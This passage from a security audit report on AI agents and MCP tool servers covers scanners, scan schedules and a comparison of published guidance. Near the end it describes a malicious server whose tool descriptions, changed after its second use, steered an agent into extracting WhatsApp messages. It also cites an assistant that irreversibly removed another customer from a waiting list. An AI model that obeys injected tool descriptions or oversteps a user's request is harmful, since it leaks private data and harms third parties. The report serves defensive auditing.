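Some newer scanners analyse the code as well. *VIPER-MCP*'s own scanner confirms suspected flaws by running the server. It raised no false alarms on harmless servers, but it missed types of flaw that it doesn't model, such as SQL injection. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a scanner that reported 150 findings on a random sample of 100 servers. Manual checking confirmed 124 of the findings (82.67%).

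Automation can still help with hygiene checks. Checking whether a server answers without a token is much easier than judging whether its description is hostile, and a tester can confirm an alert by repeating one request. A company with one agent should confirm every alert by hand. A company with thousands of agents can't, so it should measure the precision of each type of alert on a sample before deciding which ones to act on automatically.

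### How often to repeat the checks

Padilla confirmed 464 public servers on 21 July 2026 and couldn't find 193 of them (41.6%) three days later. Some of the missing servers probably still existed. The second scan found only 25 new servers, and a population shrinking that fast would soon disappear, yet Padilla describes it as growing rapidly. A server would also have counted as gone if it was briefly offline or if a discovery source failed to list it again.

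Even so, many test servers clearly don't last long, and an occasional scan will miss them. If a server runs for $L$ days and the company scans every $T$ days, the chance that a scan catches it is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{L}{T}\right)$$

Scanning every 30 days gives a 10% chance of finding a server that runs for three days. Scanning weekly raises the chance to 43%, and scanning daily will find it.

The servers that Padilla had rated critical lasted longer, with only 9 of 41 (22%) missing from the second scan. Padilla warns that a missing server may not have been fixed, since the same code may reappear at another address. A company that finds an open server of its own should therefore look for the code and whoever deployed it, and not close the finding just because the address has stopped responding.

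Servers that stay online change too. Among 8,900 registry servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address, and 370 (4.2%) had kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Most of those moves were surely routine, but clients that had already installed the servers got no notice. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a company that relies on somebody else's tool server should save the server's host name and tool list and check every day whether either has changed.

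AWS lists yearly access reviews, copied from the schedule for employees, as a common mistake, because agents' permissions can change much faster. No study shows which schedule works best, but this one would suit the sales company:

| Check | When to repeat it |
|---|---|
| Scan for servers that ask for no credential | Every day, automatically |
| Search for secrets and plain addresses in code | With every code change |
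| Two-user test and misplaced tokens | Before every release of the assistant or tool server, and after changes to login settings |
| Full inventory, including the vendor's answers | Every three months |
| Revocation test | Twice a year, and after a change of vendor |

### What the published lists cover

Several organisations publish lists that a tester could use instead of starting from nothing. None covers all four weaknesses well:

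| List | Unencrypted traffic | Tool servers without a credential | Shared credentials for users' requests | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ten misconfigurations | Search for non-HTTPS requests | Only agents without a login | Maker credentials only | Hardcoded secrets, orphaned and dormant agents |
| Palo Alto Networks, risk ratings | Nothing | Only agents without a login (critical) | Agents without delegated permission (high) | Dormant agents (medium) |
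| AWS, maturity levels | Mutual TLS where required, from level 2 | Authentication of every call, as a general aim | User's identity in the token, from level 4 | Regular replacement from level 2, central token store from level 3 |
| OWASP, ten agentic risks | Messages between agents | No separate entry | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials, under the same entry |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Mutual TLS for every call | Mutual TLS for every call | Describes the problem, no rule on delegation | Agent register, short-lived credentials |
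| NSA, MCP guidance | Notes that MCP can't enforce it | Regular scans | Nothing | Inventory of agents and tools |

Microsoft's list, from February 2026, is the most practical because most entries include a ready-made search. But it covers only agents in Copilot Studio, and its search for missing authentication finds agents that people can open without signing in. A separate search lists agents with MCP tools but doesn't test whether the tool servers require a credential. Microsoft also advises administrators to replace the maker's credentials with "user-based or system-based authentication", but a company that chose system-based authentication could end up with a shared service credential.

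Palo Alto Networks has no rating for unencrypted traffic. The closest issue it lists is weak authentication, such as an outdated login method that exposes credentials to interception, and it rates that medium. It sensibly gives a high rating to its own scanner losing access to a platform. The untested hop in the sales company's audit deserves similar attention.

The AWS levels describe an organisation's progress, so they don't give a pass or a fail. Agents share keys at level 1, and each agent has its own role at level 2. The user's identity doesn't reach the services behind the agent until level 4, so a company could reach level 3 with a sales assistant that still gives every representative access to all 5,000 records. A company whose agent answers many users should add the level 4 control much earlier.

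In December 2025, OWASP (2025), a nonprofit community that publishes free security guides, announced a list of ten kinds of risk for agentic applications, such as hijacked goals, poisoned memory and rogue agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises each in a line, and two are similar to the four weaknesses. Identity and privilege abuse includes inherited credentials, and insecure inter-agent communication includes interception. The list helps a tester decide which risks to consider, but the tester would still have to work out what to send and which reply counts as a pass.

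The two government documents are non-binding guidance. CISA (2026) announced the six-agency guidance on 1 May. That guidance makes strict technical recommendations: mutual TLS for every call between agents and services, a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, and credentials that expire when the job is done. It also describes a confused deputy, a procurement agent whose broad access lets an attacker approve payments. But it doesn't say when an agent should act with the user's authority instead of its own. It mentions OAuth only in an appendix, as one of several frameworks, and contains no test procedure. The sales company could follow much of this advice by giving its assistant a certificate and a register entry, and still fail the two-user test.

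The same guidance says organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, that might rule out an assistant with access to 5,000 customer records, however well the company built it.

The NSA's document, also from May 2026, is more specific about MCP. It recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and running tools that handle private data locally where possible. It suggests scanning for servers that lack authentication, have known flaws, were never approved, or have uncontrolled internet access. It notes that MCP has no mandatory rules for renewing or revoking tokens. Its recommendations don't distinguish shared credentials from delegated ones, and its inventory covers agents and tools but not the credentials they use.

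The tester found the summary folder by using the map, which showed the night job writing to a place where the daytime assistant reads. None of the six lists would have led the tester directly to that folder.

### What a clean result leaves open

Even if the company makes every repair, the vendor supplies its evidence and a second audit finds nothing, planted text could still mislead the assistant into misusing its valid tokens. The assistant could also do harm while carrying out an honest request. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses an AI assistant whose user had asked only for a gym class booking. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the booking system's rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

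The Directorate treats the case as unintended behaviour, but it may have been partly a flaw in how the system was built. Unless the agent had staff rights, the booking system was letting one customer change another's place on the list, and a test with two user accounts could have revealed that without involving the model. If the agent had instead cancelled one of its own user's classes to make room, no connection check would have found anything wrong.

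A hostile tool server can also pass every check, because neither TLS nor OAuth shows that the server's operator is honest. The NSA cites a demonstration in which an agent was connected to both a legitimate WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to extract messages through the legitimate one. The malicious server showed harmless descriptions at first and switched to the hostile ones after its second use, so a test at installation would have found nothing. This attack is less likely at the sales company, which runs its own tool server. If the company adds an outside calendar server, it has to decide whether it trusts the operator, and it should not connect that server to any agent that can read customer records.

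A clean result also doesn't cover the time before the test. The nightly key may have been in the load balancer's log for 14 months, and the old tool server answered requests from anyone on the office network for as long as it ran. The repairs stop further access, but only the old logs can show whether somebody has already copied the records, and the company may not have kept them long enough.
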